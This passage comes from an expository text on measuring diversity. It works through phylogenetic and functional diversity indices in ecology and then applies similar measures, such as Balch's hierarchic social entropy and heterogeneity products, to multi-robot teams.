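The sum runs over the branches of the tree, where ℓ is the length of a branch and p is the share of all individuals that descend from it. If the three species in the pond are equally common, the trunk contributes nothing because every individual descends from it. The newt branch contributes 22.0, the shared frog branch 13.5 and the two final branches 3.7 each, for a total of 42.8. If all three species had separated at the root, the total would be 100 × ln 3, or 109.9.

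Phylogenetic Hill numbers put PD and this entropy on one scale. At order 0, the number is PD divided by the age of the tree. At order 1, it is the exponential of the ratio of phylogenetic entropy to that age. At order 2, it is the reciprocal of the expected fraction of history that two random individuals share, which for the pond is again 1/(1 − Q). The table shows the effective numbers for the pond when its three species are equally common and distance depends on ancestry.

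| Measure | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill number | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Functional Hill number | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Similarity-sensitive diversity | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| Phylogenetic Hill number | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.41 |

Leinster and Cobbold's formula can reproduce the phylogenetic Hill numbers, but usually only if the similarity of species i to species j may differ from that of j to i. The theorem about a single most diverse community does not cover such asymmetric similarities, and Leinster and Meckes give a two-species example in which it fails.

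### How the distance scale changes the result

Two ecologists who agree about the animals and the trait can still disagree about which pond is most diverse if they turn differences in length into distances in different ways. For distances that run from 0 to infinity, Leinster and Cobbold suggest the similarity e^(−ud), where d is the distance and u is a constant that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The table shows the shares that maximise diversity for several choices, with d in centimetres.

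| What is maximised | 10 cm newt | 6 cm frog | 5 cm frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, squared difference in length | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Q, plain difference | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Q, square root of the difference | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Similarity-sensitive diversity, u = 0.1 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| Similarity-sensitive diversity, u = 2 | 36% | 32% | 32% |

Taking the square root makes large differences count for less, which is enough to keep the 6 cm frog. The constant u also changes the amount of diversity, with a maximum of 1.25 effective species when u is 0.1 and 2.76 when u is 2. With a small enough u, all three species count as one, and with a large enough u they count as three. An effective number that takes similarity into account therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the scale.

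These choices are easy to miss. *Dimensions of biodiversity loss*, a study of European bees, used Q to measure three kinds of diversity. It set all distances between species to 1 for species diversity, took square roots of the trait distances for functional diversity, and halved the distances along the family tree for phylogenetic diversity. According to the documentation for *qrao*, a function in the statistical language R, other R functions for Q may square the distances and halve the result, so two programs can give different values for the same data.

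Researchers sometimes choose the scale to make the calculation easier. The general method for finding the most diverse community checks every subset of species, and each additional species doubles the number of subsets. Leinster and Meckes report that 25 species took a few seconds on a laptop, but hundreds would be infeasible. *Quality-diversity in dissimilarity spaces* (2022), which uses the most diverse distribution to guide a search algorithm, rescales the similarities so that solving one set of linear equations is enough.

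## Measuring functional diversity from traits

In the pond example, the distances between species came from a family tree or a single trait. Ecologists who measure functional diversity usually calculate these distances from several traits at once. *A protocol for reproducible functional diversity analyses* (Palacio, Callaghan and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 10,000 papers on functional diversity from 2010 to 2020, and more than 1,800 in 2021.

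In most of these studies, ecologists choose traits, put them on a common scale and calculate the distance between each pair of species. Many then represent the species as points in trait space, where species with similar traits are close together. The last step is to compute an index from the distances or the points.

### From traits to distances

The raw data are a table with a row for each species and a column for each trait. *Global conservation prioritization areas in three dimensions of crocodilian diversity* uses 13 traits of crocodiles and their relatives, including body size, bite force, nest type, salt tolerance and the ability to dig burrows.

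Numerical traits need a common scale so that the units don't affect the result. Measuring height in millimetres instead of centimetres would make differences in height ten times as large but leave differences in flowering date unchanged. Ecologists either subtract each trait's mean and divide by its standard deviation, or divide each trait by its range. They can then use the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across traits.

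Nest type has no numerical value, so a table that includes it needs a different measure. The usual choice is Gower distance, a weighted average over the traits:

d = Σ wₖdₖ / Σ wₖ

For a numerical trait, dₖ is the difference between the two species' values divided by the range of the trait. For a categorical trait, it is 0 if the species match and 1 if they don't. The weight wₖ is normally 1, but 0 if either value is missing. Suppose the plants in a study are between 10 and 110 cm tall. A 20 cm grass and a 60 cm herb differ by 0.4 in height and by 1 in growth form. If nobody has recorded when the herb flowers, that trait has weight 0 and the distance is (0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.7.

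Equal weights don't give traits equal influence. If heights are spread evenly over their range, two random species differ by 1/3 of that range on average. A yes-or-no trait that half the species have gives an average difference of 1/2, so it contributes 50% more than height. One unusual species can also change the scale for all the others. If the study included a tree 10 metres tall, the scaled height differences between the other plants would shrink to about a tenth of their previous size.

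Software sometimes chooses the distance automatically. According to *Measuring Functional Diversity (FD) from Multiple Traits* (Laliberté, Legendre and Shipley, 2026), the manual for a popular R package, the program uses Euclidean distance if all traits are numerical, no values are missing and the user has set no weights. Otherwise it uses Gower distance, so a single missing value is enough to change which distance it uses.

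### Placing species in trait space

Trait space for two numerical traits is a graph with one trait on each axis. When ecologists start from Gower distances, they use principal coordinates analysis to calculate positions for the species from the distances between them.

Sometimes no set of positions matches the distances. For example, four plants might be described by three yes-or-no traits: woody, thorny and nitrogen-fixing. The first plant has none of these traits, and each of the others has a different one. The Gower distance is 1/3 between the first plant and any other, and 2/3 between any two of the others. The first plant would therefore have to be halfway between each pair of the others, but no point is the midpoint of all three sides of a triangle. By default, the package takes the square root of every distance. This works here because the new distances match those between four corners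 of a cube. The package offers other corrections for cases where the square root doesn't work.

Ecologists often keep only some of the axes. *High taxonomic resolution surveys and trait-based analyses reveal multiple benthic regimes*, a study of Indonesian reefs, compared how closely spaces of up to ten axes reproduced the original distances. It kept four because a fifth improved the match only slightly.

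### The length of a functional tree

The simplest way to measure functional diversity is to sort species into functional groups and count the groups. But this requires dividing continuous traits into categories, often at arbitrary points. *Functional diversity (FD), species richness and community composition* (Petchey and Gaston, 2002) proposed a measure that avoids this division. The measure, FD, is the total branch length of a tree that joins species according to their traits. It is calculated in the same way as Faith's phylogenetic diversity, but on a tree that shows trait similarity instead of ancestry.

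In the pond, the 6 cm and 5 cm frogs are the two most similar species, so they join first, at a height of 1, the difference between them. The 10 cm newt differs from the frogs by 4 and 5 cm, and under the common "average linkage" rule it joins them at the average, 4.5. Each frog has a branch of length 1, the branch the frogs share is 3.5 and the newt's is 4.5, so FD, the total branch length, is 10.

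The tree distorts the distances by placing the newt equally far from both frogs. FD also depends on the rule for joining species. It is 9 if the newt joins at its smallest distance from a frog and 11 if it joins at its largest. *Functional-diversity indices can be driven by methodological choices and species richness* used a randomisation procedure to study how often such choices change a study's biological conclusions.

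### Four indices of position and spread

Other indices use the positions of species in trait space directly. The examples below use three imaginary meadows, each with five plant species. The traits are height, from 10 to 110 cm, and the day of the year when flowering starts, from 100 to 200. Rescaling each trait by its range puts both on a scale from 0 to 1.

In meadow A, four species occupy the corners of this trait space (short and early, short and late, tall and early, tall and late) and a fifth is in the middle. The middle species makes up 80% of the plants, and each corner species 5%. Meadow B's five species are arranged in the same pattern but half as far apart, so its corner species are 35 or 85 cm tall and start to flower on day 125 or 175. They are all equally common. Meadow C has the same species as A, but the short, early species makes up 80% of the plants and each of the others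 5%.

Functional richness is the volume of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the species. With two traits, the volume is an area, and the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Functional richness is 1 for meadows A and C and 0.25 for meadow B. It differs from richness, the number of types, which is five in all three meadows.

Villéger, Mason and Mouillot adopted this measure in 2008 and added two that take abundance into account. Functional evenness starts from the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of lines that connects all the species. One divides the length of each line by the combined share of the two species that it joins, then expresses the result as a fraction of the total for all lines. With fₗ for the fraction that belongs to line l,

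functional evenness = (Σ min(fₗ, 1/(S − 1)) − 1/(S − 1)) / (1 − 1/(S − 1))

The value is 1 if all the fractions are equal. In all three meadows, the tree has four equally long lines from the middle species to the corners. In A, every line joins a species with 80% to one with 5%, so the fractions are equal and functional evenness is 1, even though one species dominates the meadow. In C, one line joins species with a combined share of 85%, and the other three join species with a combined share of 10%. The fractions are 0.04, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.32. Capping each at 1/4 and adding them gives 0.79, so functional evenness is (0.79 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.72.

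Functional divergence shows whether the common species are near the edge of the occupied space or near its centre. The centre is the average position of the hull's corners, and d̄ is the species' average distance from it, without regard to abundance. Then

functional divergence = (Δd + d̄) / (Δ|d| + d̄)

where Δd is the average difference between a plant's distance from the centre and d̄, and Δ|d| is the same average without minus signs. In A, d̄ is 0.566, Δd is −0.424 and Δ|d| is 0.481, so functional divergence is 0.14. In C, where 95% of the plants belong to corner species, it is 0.92.

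Laliberte and Legendre (2010), in *A Distance-based Framework for Measuring Functional Diversity from Multiple Traits*, added functional dispersion, the average distance of the individuals from their own average position:

functional dispersion = Σ pᵢzᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of species i and zᵢ is its distance from that average position, which shifts towards the common species. In A, the average position is at the middle species, and the other 20% of the plants are 0.707 away, so functional dispersion is 0.14. The index is close to Rao's quadratic entropy, and the two were strongly correlated in simulations.

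| Index | Meadow A | Meadow B | Meadow C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD (average linkage) | 4.64 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| Functional richness | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Functional evenness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Functional divergence | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Functional dispersion | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Meadow A has four times the functional richness of B but only half its functional dispersion, because A has more extreme species but most of its plants have similar, intermediate traits. Functional divergence is easy to misread because it depends on how far plants are from the centre of the hull, not from one another. C therefore scores highest even though two plants chosen from it at random have a 65% chance of belonging to the same species.

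Mammola, Carmona and colleagues (2021), in *Concepts and applications in functional diversity*, sort the indices by how they summarise the differences between species. FD and functional richness reflect the total amount of difference, functional dispersion and divergence the average difference, and functional evenness the regularity of the differences. Covering all three therefore takes several indices. In the preprint of their review, Mammola and colleagues advise against combining an index based on a hull with one based on a spanning tree and one based on distances to a centre, as many users of the R package do. Such indices may disagree because of their algorithms and not because of the community.

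### Outliers and small samples

The convex hull depends only on the most extreme species. Suppose meadow B has 1,000 plants and a single plant of the tall, late species from meadow A takes root there. Functional richness rises from 0.25 to 0.375, while functional dispersion stays at 0.283. But a new species inside the hull adds nothing to functional richness, however different it is from its neighbours.

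A hull also needs more species than traits. Two species in a two-trait space form a line, which has no area. Functional evenness is also undefined for two species, because the tree has only one line and the formula becomes 0/0. A hull with barely enough species is not very informative, and the R package offers a stricter rule that requires at least 2ᵗ species for t traits, or 1,024 species for ten traits. The usual remedy is to compute the hull from only the first few axes of trait space, which discards some of the trait information.

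In 2009, the ecologist János Podani concluded that functional diversity research could do without convex hulls because so many other methods existed, but ecologists kept using them. A newer alternative is the probabilistic hypervolume, which places a small cloud of probability around each species and adds the clouds together, so trait space can have dense regions, sparse regions and holes. *Functional Trait Space Reveals Resource Use Strategies of Woody Plants* (January 2026) uses this method to compare trees with shrubs. Hypervolumes avoid the assumption that the space between extreme species is full, but the result depends on how wide the clouds are, and Mammola and colleagues report that there are no clear guidelines for such settings. The number of observations required also grows exponentially with the number of traits, as it does for hulls.

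### How many traits to use

The number of traits in a study often depends on what researchers had time to measure. Ohlert, Kimmel and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of trait number and correlation on functional diversity metrics*, tested whether this number affects comparisons between communities. They computed eight indices for six grassland communities in Minnesota and New Mexico, using every combination of two or more traits from the nine or ten they had for each species.

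Functional dispersion did not depend on the number of traits when it was based on Gower distance, which is an average over traits. With Euclidean distance it rose, because each new trait adds another squared difference. Adding traits did not change how the communities ranked on functional dispersion or Rao's quadratic entropy with either distance, but it did change how they ranked on functional evenness and functional divergence. For example, one Minnesota community had higher functional evenness than one in New Mexico when the researchers used four traits but lower when they used eight, so two careful studies of the same grasslands could reach opposite conclusions.

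This is good evidence against relying on functional evenness without checking other sets of traits. The evidence that functional dispersion is stable is weaker, because the six communities come from only two sites, and the four in Minnesota are the same mixture of sixteen planted species under different levels of carbon dioxide and nitrogen.

Correlated traits may also distort an index, since including two measures of leaf toughness would count toughness twice. Earlier simulations found that hull volume shrinks as traits become more correlated. Ohlert and colleagues found no consistent effect of correlation on any index, but few of their trait combinations had correlations above 0.8, the level at which some ecologists recommend dropping a trait.

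### Correcting for the number of species

Functional diversity is less useful if it only tracks the number of species, which is much easier to measure. *Testing the Link between Functional Diversity and Ecosystem Functioning* found that the number of species planted in a Minnesota grassland experiment correlated with FD at 0.79 and with hull volume at 0.70.

Some correlation between functional richness and the number of species is inevitable. Suppose a region has five plant species with heights of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 cm. With one trait, functional richness is the range. Averaged over all possible sets of each size, the range is 20 cm for two species, 30 for three, 36 for four and 40 for five. A meadow with more species will therefore tend to have higher functional richness even if chance alone determined which species live there.

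Ecologists correct for this with a null model, which generates random communities with the same number of species as the real one. They compute the index for each random community, subtract the average from the observed value and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the standardised effect size. If a meadow contains the three shortest species, its range is 20 cm. The ten possible sets of three have an average range of 30 cm and a standard deviation of 7.7 cm, so the standardised effect size is −1.3. Real studies have too many possible sets to list, so a computer draws perhaps a thousand at random.

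A strongly negative value suggests that the environment has excluded species without suitable traits, while a strongly positive value suggests that competition has prevented similar species from living together. The meadow's value is not evidence of either, because three of the ten sets have a range of 20 cm or less.

The result also depends on which species the ecologist counts as candidates. If the region also has five tree species whose heights are metres apart, there are 120 possible sets of three, and still only three with a range of 20 cm or less. Many researchers would call that 2.5% significant, but nothing in the meadow has changed, and the result shows only that trees don't grow there. The choice of index matters too. *Functional diversity measures* compared how well different indices detect the processes that assemble communities, and reports that some did so efficiently and others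 poorly.

Researchers disagree about whether functional dispersion needs this correction. Laliberté and colleagues write that species richness does not affect it, by construction. Mammola and colleagues write that it rises with richness and then levels off, like Rao's quadratic entropy. Both are partly right, because adding a species does not automatically increase functional dispersion, but a small set of random species tends to lie close to its own average. If the species are equally common and their traits follow a normal distribution, the expected functional dispersion of S species is √(1 − 1/S) times its limit. That is 71% for two species, 95% for ten and 99% for fifty, so the correction matters mainly for communities with very few species.

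### Effect traits and response traits

Ecologists also disagree about which traits count as functional, and Mammola and Palacio (2024), in *Journal Club*, describe the debates as heated. A common definition, which *A New Measure of Functional Evenness and Some of Its Properties* uses, covers any attribute that affects an organism's fitness through its growth, reproduction or survival. But a trait can help a plant survive while having little effect on its ecosystem.

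An effect trait influences what a species does to its ecosystem. Clover, for example, enriches the soil by hosting bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. A response trait influences how a species reacts to a change in its environment. Deep roots, for instance, help a plant survive a drought. Some traits, such as height, are both. A tall plant shades its neighbours and is more exposed to wind.

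An index that combines different traits can hide what an ecologist needs to know. Suppose one meadow has four equally common species that all fix nitrogen, two with roots 10 cm deep and two with roots 100 cm deep. A second meadow also has four equally common species, all with roots 10 cm deep, but only two of them fix nitrogen. The average Gower distance between two different species, calculated from these two traits, is 1/3 in both meadows. Yet a drought that killed every shallow-rooted plant would leave two nitrogen-fixing species in the first meadow and none in the second.

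The 13 crocodilian traits mix the two types in the same way. Burrowing is an effect trait, because burrows change the habitat for other animals, while tolerance of salt and tolerance of extreme climates are response traits. The resulting FD reasonably summarizes how varied crocodilians are, but it can't show whether the species that dig burrows would all be vulnerable to the same change in climate. Ohlert and colleagues recommend choosing traits to fit the question, and cite as an example a drought study that used only traits related to how plants handle water.

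## The first diversity measures for robot teams

Ecological indices require a list of species or a table of traits, and Balch had neither for the robots. They were physically identical and differed only in the policies they had learned, so a table of sizes and speeds would have shown no differences. Balch first defined an entropy for teams already sorted into kinds, then a number for how differently two robots behave, and finally combined the two in a measure that doesn't require sorting the robots in advance.

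### Entropy for a team sorted into kinds

Simple social entropy is Shannon entropy with kinds of robot in place of species:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the robots in kind i, and the entropy is in bits. If three robots in a team of four behave alike and one behaves differently, the entropy is 0.811. It is 0 if all four behave alike and 2 if no two do. Balch took the name from K. Bailey's *Social Entropy Theory* (1990), a book about human societies.

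Balch justified the formula with Shannon's three conditions. The condition about breaking a choice into steps is useful in robotics because engineers sometimes build a large team out of smaller ones. If the smaller teams have no kinds of robot in common, engineers can calculate the large team's entropy from the smaller teams' sizes and entropies.

Balch also considered an index of ethnic diversity that *USA Today* published. It is the probability that two randomly chosen people differ in ethnicity, which is the same as the Gini-Simpson index. Balch rejected it because it doesn't meet the condition about steps.

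Lybäck's thesis, *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems* (1999), compared the entropy of player positioning in a simulated soccer team with the team's performance. Lybäck warned that the experiment was small and did not support the thesis's wider theories. Lybäck also pointed out that some differences between agents come from the rules of a task and not from learning. For example, soccer allows a team only one goalkeeper, so a team with one goalkeeper and ten identical field players has an entropy of 0.44 bits before anyone trains it.

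The main weakness of simple social entropy is that it does not depend on how different the kinds are. Balch illustrates this with four agents that stay close together and a fifth that moves away from them. At first the fifth agent is close enough to count as the same kind, so the entropy is 0. A tiny movement across a boundary that someone has to choose then raises the entropy to 0.72, where it stays however far the agent goes.

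### Comparing two robots

To replace that line with a distance, Balch needed a numerical measure of how differently two robots behave. He imagined an "evaluation chamber" that would expose each robot to every possible situation and record its responses. The difference between two robots would be the total difference between their recorded responses. Nobody could build such a chamber, but an engineer can get a similar result by comparing the robots' policies directly, one perceptual state at a time.

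Some states are much more common than others, so Balch weights each disagreement by how often the robots are in that state:

D(a, b) = Σ ½(pₐ(s) + p_b(s)) × |πₐ(s) − π_b(s)|

The sum runs over all states s. Here pₐ(s) is the share of its time that robot a spends in state s, and πₐ(s) is the action it takes there. For actions with no natural scale, such as "wander" and "go to the red bin", the difference between two actions is 0 if they are the same and 1 otherwise. The behavioural difference D therefore lies between 0 and 1.

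The red-bin and blue-bin foraging policies differ in six of the sixteen states. A plain average would give a difference of 6/16, or 0.375, but four of the states are impossible because they put a robot at both bins at once, and the average would count them as agreement. With Balch's weights, these states have no effect.

The six states are the possible states in which a robot is holding an object. The behavioural difference is therefore the share of time each robot spends carrying something, averaged over the two robots. With the frequencies in Balch's example, the formula gives 0.60. The preprint gives 0.55, apparently because one row of the table lists a difference of 0 that should be positive.

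The weights make D depend on the surroundings as well as on the policies. Moving the bins further from the objects would make both robots spend more time carrying, and D would rise even though neither policy had changed. This is reasonable for a measure of how differently two robots act in practice, but values from different arenas are not directly comparable.

### Hierarchic Social Entropy

Given the distance between every two robots, a clustering algorithm can sort them into groups in which no two robots differ by more than a threshold h. At h = 0, only robots that behave identically share a group. As h rises, groups merge until the whole team is in one. Balch borrowed this method from numerical taxonomy, the branch of biology that classifies organisms by calculating the distances between them. Taxonomists draw the result as a tree called a dendrogram. Petchey and Gaston later used the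 same kind of tree for FD.

Any single threshold is arbitrary, so Balch uses them all. Hierarchic Social Entropy, or HSE, is the area under the graph of simple social entropy against the threshold:

HSE = ∫ H(h) dh, from h = 0 to infinity

The area is finite because the entropy is 0 once h is large enough to put all the robots in one group. If no two robots can differ by more than 1, the integral can stop at h = 1.

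Balch considers two teams of three robots each. In both teams, two of the robots differ by x. The third differs from each of them by 2x in the first team and 4x in the second.

| Grouping | Entropy | Thresholds in the first team | Thresholds in the second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three single robots | 1.585 | 0 to x | 0 to x |
| A pair and a single robot | 0.918 | x to 2x | x to 4x |
| One group of three | 0 | 2x and above | 4x and above |
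| HSE | | 2.50x | 4.34x |

For the first team, the area is 1.585 × x + 0.918 × x, or 2.50x. For the second, the middle step is three times as wide, so the area is 1.585 × x + 0.918 × 3x, or 4.34x. The preprint gives 2.396x and 4.018x because it uses 0.811 as the entropy of a pair and a single robot, which is the value for shares of 3/4 and 1/4 instead of 2/3 and 1/3. The error does not affect Balch's conclusion that the second team is more diverse, but it lowers the ratio of the two areas from 1.73 to 1.68.

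The ratio is the same whether x is a millionth or a million. Balch calls this scale invariance, although HSE itself doubles when every difference doubles.

HSE also corrects the weakness of simple social entropy. In Balch's drawing of the fifth agent, HSE rises from 0.38 to 0.42 when the agent crosses the old boundary and then to 0.74 when it moves far away. If the distance between robots can only be 0 (identical) or 1 (completely different), the grouping is the same at every threshold below 1, so HSE equals simple social entropy.

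### HSE and phylogenetic entropy

HSE is the same quantity as phylogenetic entropy, which Allen, Kon and Bar-Yam published nine years later, provided that every robot is in exactly one group at each threshold. Each group then corresponds to a branch of the dendrogram. The branch starts at the threshold where the group forms and ends at the threshold where it merges with another. While it exists, a group that contains a share p of the robots adds −p log p to the entropy. Over all thresholds it therefore adds −ℓ p log p, where ℓ is the length of the branch. Adding up all the branches gives

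HSE = −Σ ℓ p log p

which is the formula for phylogenetic entropy.

This holds for the first team of three robots. Each member of the pair has a branch of length x and a share of 1/3, and contributes 0.528x. The branch for the pair has length x and a share of 2/3, and contributes 0.390x. The third robot has a branch of length 2x and contributes 1.057x. The total is again 2.50x. Balch's integral also gives the correct phylogenetic entropy for the pond. All three species are separate from 0 to 10 million years, and the frogs form one group from 10 to 60 million years. With natural logarithms, the area is 10 × 1.099 + 50 × 0.637, or 42.8.

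The equality also shows how to interpret HSE. When all the robots are completely different, HSE is Shannon entropy, which does not obey the replication principle. A team with twice the HSE is therefore not necessarily "twice as diverse", although Balch presents HSE as a scale that allows such comparisons. The phylogenetic Hill number of order 1 does allow them. If the largest possible difference is 1, the tree has a height of 1 and this Hill number is 2 to the power of HSE. With x = 0.25, Balch's two teams have an HSE of 0.63 and 1.09, which correspond to 1.54 and 2.12 completely different robots. The second team is therefore 1.38 times as diverse as the first by this measure, whereas the ratio of their HSE values is 1.73.

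The equality can fail for Balch's clustering method, which lets groups overlap. Suppose robots A and B differ by 0.1, B and C by 0.4, and A and C by 0.5. At a threshold of 0.45, B can share a group with A or C, but A and C are too far apart to share one. Many algorithms would group B with A only, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits. Balch's method puts B in both groups to avoid an arbitrary choice and counts it twice when calculating the shares, which gives 1 bit.

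HSE for these three robots is 0.534 with overlapping groups. Without overlap, it is 0.526 if groups merge according to their most distant members and 0.434 if they merge according to their closest ones. Petchey and Gaston's FD has the same problem because it also depends on the rule for building a tree. The choice makes no difference if the distances are ultrametric, as they are in Balch's two teams, but learning does not guarantee that they will be.

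### What Balch assumed

Balch lists three assumptions behind the behavioural difference. The robots' policies must be fixed and deterministic during the comparison. The robots must be mechanically similar enough that differences in their behaviour come mainly from their policies. Differences in policy must also correlate with differences in visible behaviour.

Because of the first assumption, Balch waited until robots had settled on a stable policy before measuring them. The assumption also excludes the many neural policies that output a probability distribution, since they don't have a single action for each state. The third assumption can fail even for simple robots. If the red bin stood next to the blue one, the two foraging policies would still differ in six states, but an observer could hardly tell the robots apart.

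When the second assumption doesn't hold, HSE can fail to measure the most important difference in a team. For example, a flying robot and a wheeled robot have a behavioural difference of 0 if both follow the policy "go to the nearest object". Engineers who mix different machines therefore need a measure of what the machines can do.

One could also measure only the differences that matter for the task. According to Bettini and colleagues, Li and colleagues proposed a measure of specialisation in 2004 based on the correlation with team performance. Such a measure can't provide independent evidence that diversity improves performance, because it already includes performance.

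### Heterogeneity as a product

In *A Measure of Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Twu, Mostofi and Egerstedt (2014) wanted a measure for teams that might contain legged robots, aircraft, underwater vehicles and fixed sensors. They objected that HSE is hard to analyse mathematically because it requires solving a series of clustering problems, and that Rao's quadratic entropy can be highest when some species are absent.

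They argue that heterogeneity has two components, which they call complexity and disparity. Complexity is how widely the agents spread over the available types, and they measure it with Shannon entropy, E. Disparity is how much the agents differ, and they measure it with Rao's quadratic entropy, Q, using squared distances. Heterogeneity is the product:

heterogeneity = E × Q

A handful of marbles in three similar shades of grey has higher complexity but lower disparity than a handful of black and white marbles. The measure multiplies complexity by disparity, so a team needs some of each to score above 0, and a team with only one type of agent scores 0.

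Their main theorem is that the most heterogeneous team includes every available species. Suppose a team lacks one species, and an engineer replaces a tiny share ε of the team with robots of that species. Q changes roughly in proportion to ε. But the entropy gains a term of −ε ln ε, which is about 14 times ε when ε is a millionth, and the multiple grows without limit as ε shrinks. For a small enough ε, the gain in entropy outweighs any loss in Q, so a team that lacks a species can't have the highest score.

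The paper's example has five species at equal intervals along a line. Entropy alone is highest with 20% of the robots in each species, and Q alone with 50% at each end. The product is highest, according to the paper's equations, with 36.8% at each end, 10.0% in each of the next two species and 6.4% in the middle. Maximizing the product also keeps the 6 cm frogs in the pond, whereas maximizing Q eliminated them when the distances were squared differences in length. The best mixture for the product is 44.5% newts, 18.2% 6 cm frogs and 37.3% 5 cm frogs.

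The theorem holds however similar the species are, which is both a strength and a weakness. The entropy term counts two nearly identical species as fully separate, so an engineer can raise the score by splitting one type of robot into two that are almost the same. The table compares three teams of four robots, with entropies in bits.

| Team | Simple social entropy | HSE | E × Q |
|---|---|---|---|
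| Two identical wheeled robots and two identical flying ones, 1 apart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the two wheeled robots differ by 0.01 | 1.50 | 1.005 | 0.75 |
| Four robots, each 1 apart from the others | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

A difference of 0.01 between two robots raises the product by 50% but HSE by only 0.5%. Under the product rule, the highest-scoring version of Leinster and Meckes's forest would always include the eleventh species of pine. HSE is harder to calculate, but it is the safer choice when the boundaries between types of robot are uncertain.

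### Distances based on tasks

Calculating the product still requires a distance between species. Twu and colleagues imagine two robots, a parrot whose only ability is singing and a dog whose only ability is tail-wagging. One could compare them by weight, colour or voice, and nothing about the robots themselves determines which comparison is right. Twu and colleagues therefore base the distance on the work that the team has to do.

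Their task space is a list of tasks, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A weight could represent how often a task comes up during a mission. The functional distance between two species is

weight of the tasks that only one of them can do / weight of the tasks that at least one of them can do

It is 0 if both can do exactly the same tasks and 1 if they have no task in common.

Suppose a mission consists of taking photographs (weight 0.5), carrying supplies (0.3) and opening doors (0.2). Flying robots can take photographs and carry supplies, while wheeled robots can carry supplies and open doors. The two species differ in their ability to take photographs and open doors, so the distance between them is 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.7. For a team with equal numbers of each, E is 1 bit, Q is 0.245 and the heterogeneity is 0.245. If carrying supplies instead has a weight of 0.8 and the other two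 tasks have weights of 0.1 each, the distance falls to 0.2 and the heterogeneity of the same team falls to 0.02, about a twelfth of its value on the first mission.

This is the robotic version of the advice to choose traits that fit the question, and a heterogeneity value likewise means little without the list of tasks it is based on. Twu and colleagues also separate heterogeneity from expressiveness, their term for the range of tasks a team can accomplish. A team of identical, well-equipped robots has no heterogeneity but may be able to do more than a varied team of poorly equipped ones.

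A later application shows how easily the distance can go wrong. *Impact of Heterogeneity in Multi-Robot Systems on Collective Behaviors* (Sarma O V, Parasuraman and Pidaparti, 2020) used the product to measure simulated search-and-rescue teams. Searchers look for targets and signal when they find one, and rescuers also carry the targets to a collection point. The researchers described each robot with a behaviour tree, a diagram of its possible actions and the conditions for each, then scored the actions by complexity and added up the scores. A searcher scores 5 out of a possible 8.5. A rescuer that can search as well as a searcher scores 7. A rescuer that has no long-range sensor and doesn't listen to other rescuers scores 5.5.

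The limited rescuer differs from a searcher in more ways than the fully equipped rescuer does, because it can do something a searcher can't and lacks some of a searcher's abilities. Yet these totals place it closer to a searcher. Twu and colleagues' own distance would put the fully equipped rescuer closer. A total doesn't show which abilities two robots share, so a distance based on totals can fall even when the robots have fewer abilities in common.

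### Matrices of species and traits

An engineer with a mixed fleet may care less about its diversity than about whether some robots can do the work of others. Prorok, Hsieh and Kumar (2016) approached this question in *Adaptive Distribution of a Swarm of Heterogeneous Robots* using terms from ecology. They call the fleet a community and each type of robot a species, defined by its traits. A trait is something a robot either has or lacks, such as a camera or the ability to fit through a passage of a certain width.

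The species-trait matrix, Q, has a row for each species and a column for each trait, with a 1 where the species has the trait and a 0 where it doesn't. (This Q has nothing to do with Rao's.) A second matrix, X, lists how many robots of each species are at each site. Multiplying them gives

Y = XQ

where Y is the number of robots with each trait at each site. An operator specifies Y, for example ten cameras at one site and twenty at another, and doesn't need to decide which robots should carry them.

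A fleet of three species shows how the matrix reveals redundancy.

| Species | Camera | Gripper | Fits through a narrow passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hauler | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All-rounder | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two columns only, the all-rounder's row is the sum of the other two, so a scout and a hauler together can replace an all-rounder. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that can be built from the remaining rows by adding, subtracting and multiplying by constants. Here the rank is 2, although there are three species.

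Suppose the fleet has ten robots of each species, and two sites each need ten cameras and ten grippers. The operator could send all the all-rounders to the first site and all the scouts and haulers to the second. The operator could then swap any number of the all-rounders, each for one scout and one hauler, so there are eleven solutions in all. With the third column included, the rank is 3, and only one of these solutions is left if the operator also specifies how many robots at each site must fit through a narrow passage.

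Prorok and colleagues state that, in general, many distributions of robots provide the required traits if the rank is lower than the number of species, but only one does if the two are equal. Redundancy therefore gives the operator a choice of distributions, and their method uses it to get the traits to the right places as quickly as possible. The robots move between sites at random, and the method calculates the rates at which each species should move. An earlier paper by Prorok, Hsieh and Kumar, *Fast Redistribution of a Swarm of Heterogeneous Robots*, gives an example with 800 simulated robots and four traits, redistributed among eight tasks.

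Rank is a limited measure of redundancy. It can't exceed the number of traits, so any fleet with more species than traits looks redundant, and adding a trait to the list can make the redundancy disappear. Rank can also count a species as redundant when replacing it would require removing other robots. Suppose four species each carry two devices: camera and gripper, radio and lamp, camera and radio, gripper and lamp. The first two species together have the same devices as the last two, so the rank is 3. But no combination of the other three species can exactly replace a camera-and-gripper robot. That would require adding a camera-and-radio robot and a gripper-and-lamp robot, then removing a radio-and-lamp robot, which is possible only if one is already at the site.

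Prorok, Hsieh and Kumar developed the idea further in a 2017 paper on how diversity affects swarm control. According to Bettini and colleagues, the paper relates the rank of the matrix to redundancy and identifies "eigenspecies", a smallest set of species that can make up for all the others. *STRATA* (Ravichandar, Shaw and Chernova, 2019) defines eigenspecies using whole numbers of robots, which rules out the subtraction. By that definition, the scout and the hauler are the eigenspecies of the first fleet when only cameras and grippers matter. In the fleet with four pairs of devices, all four species are eigenspecies, although the rank is 3.

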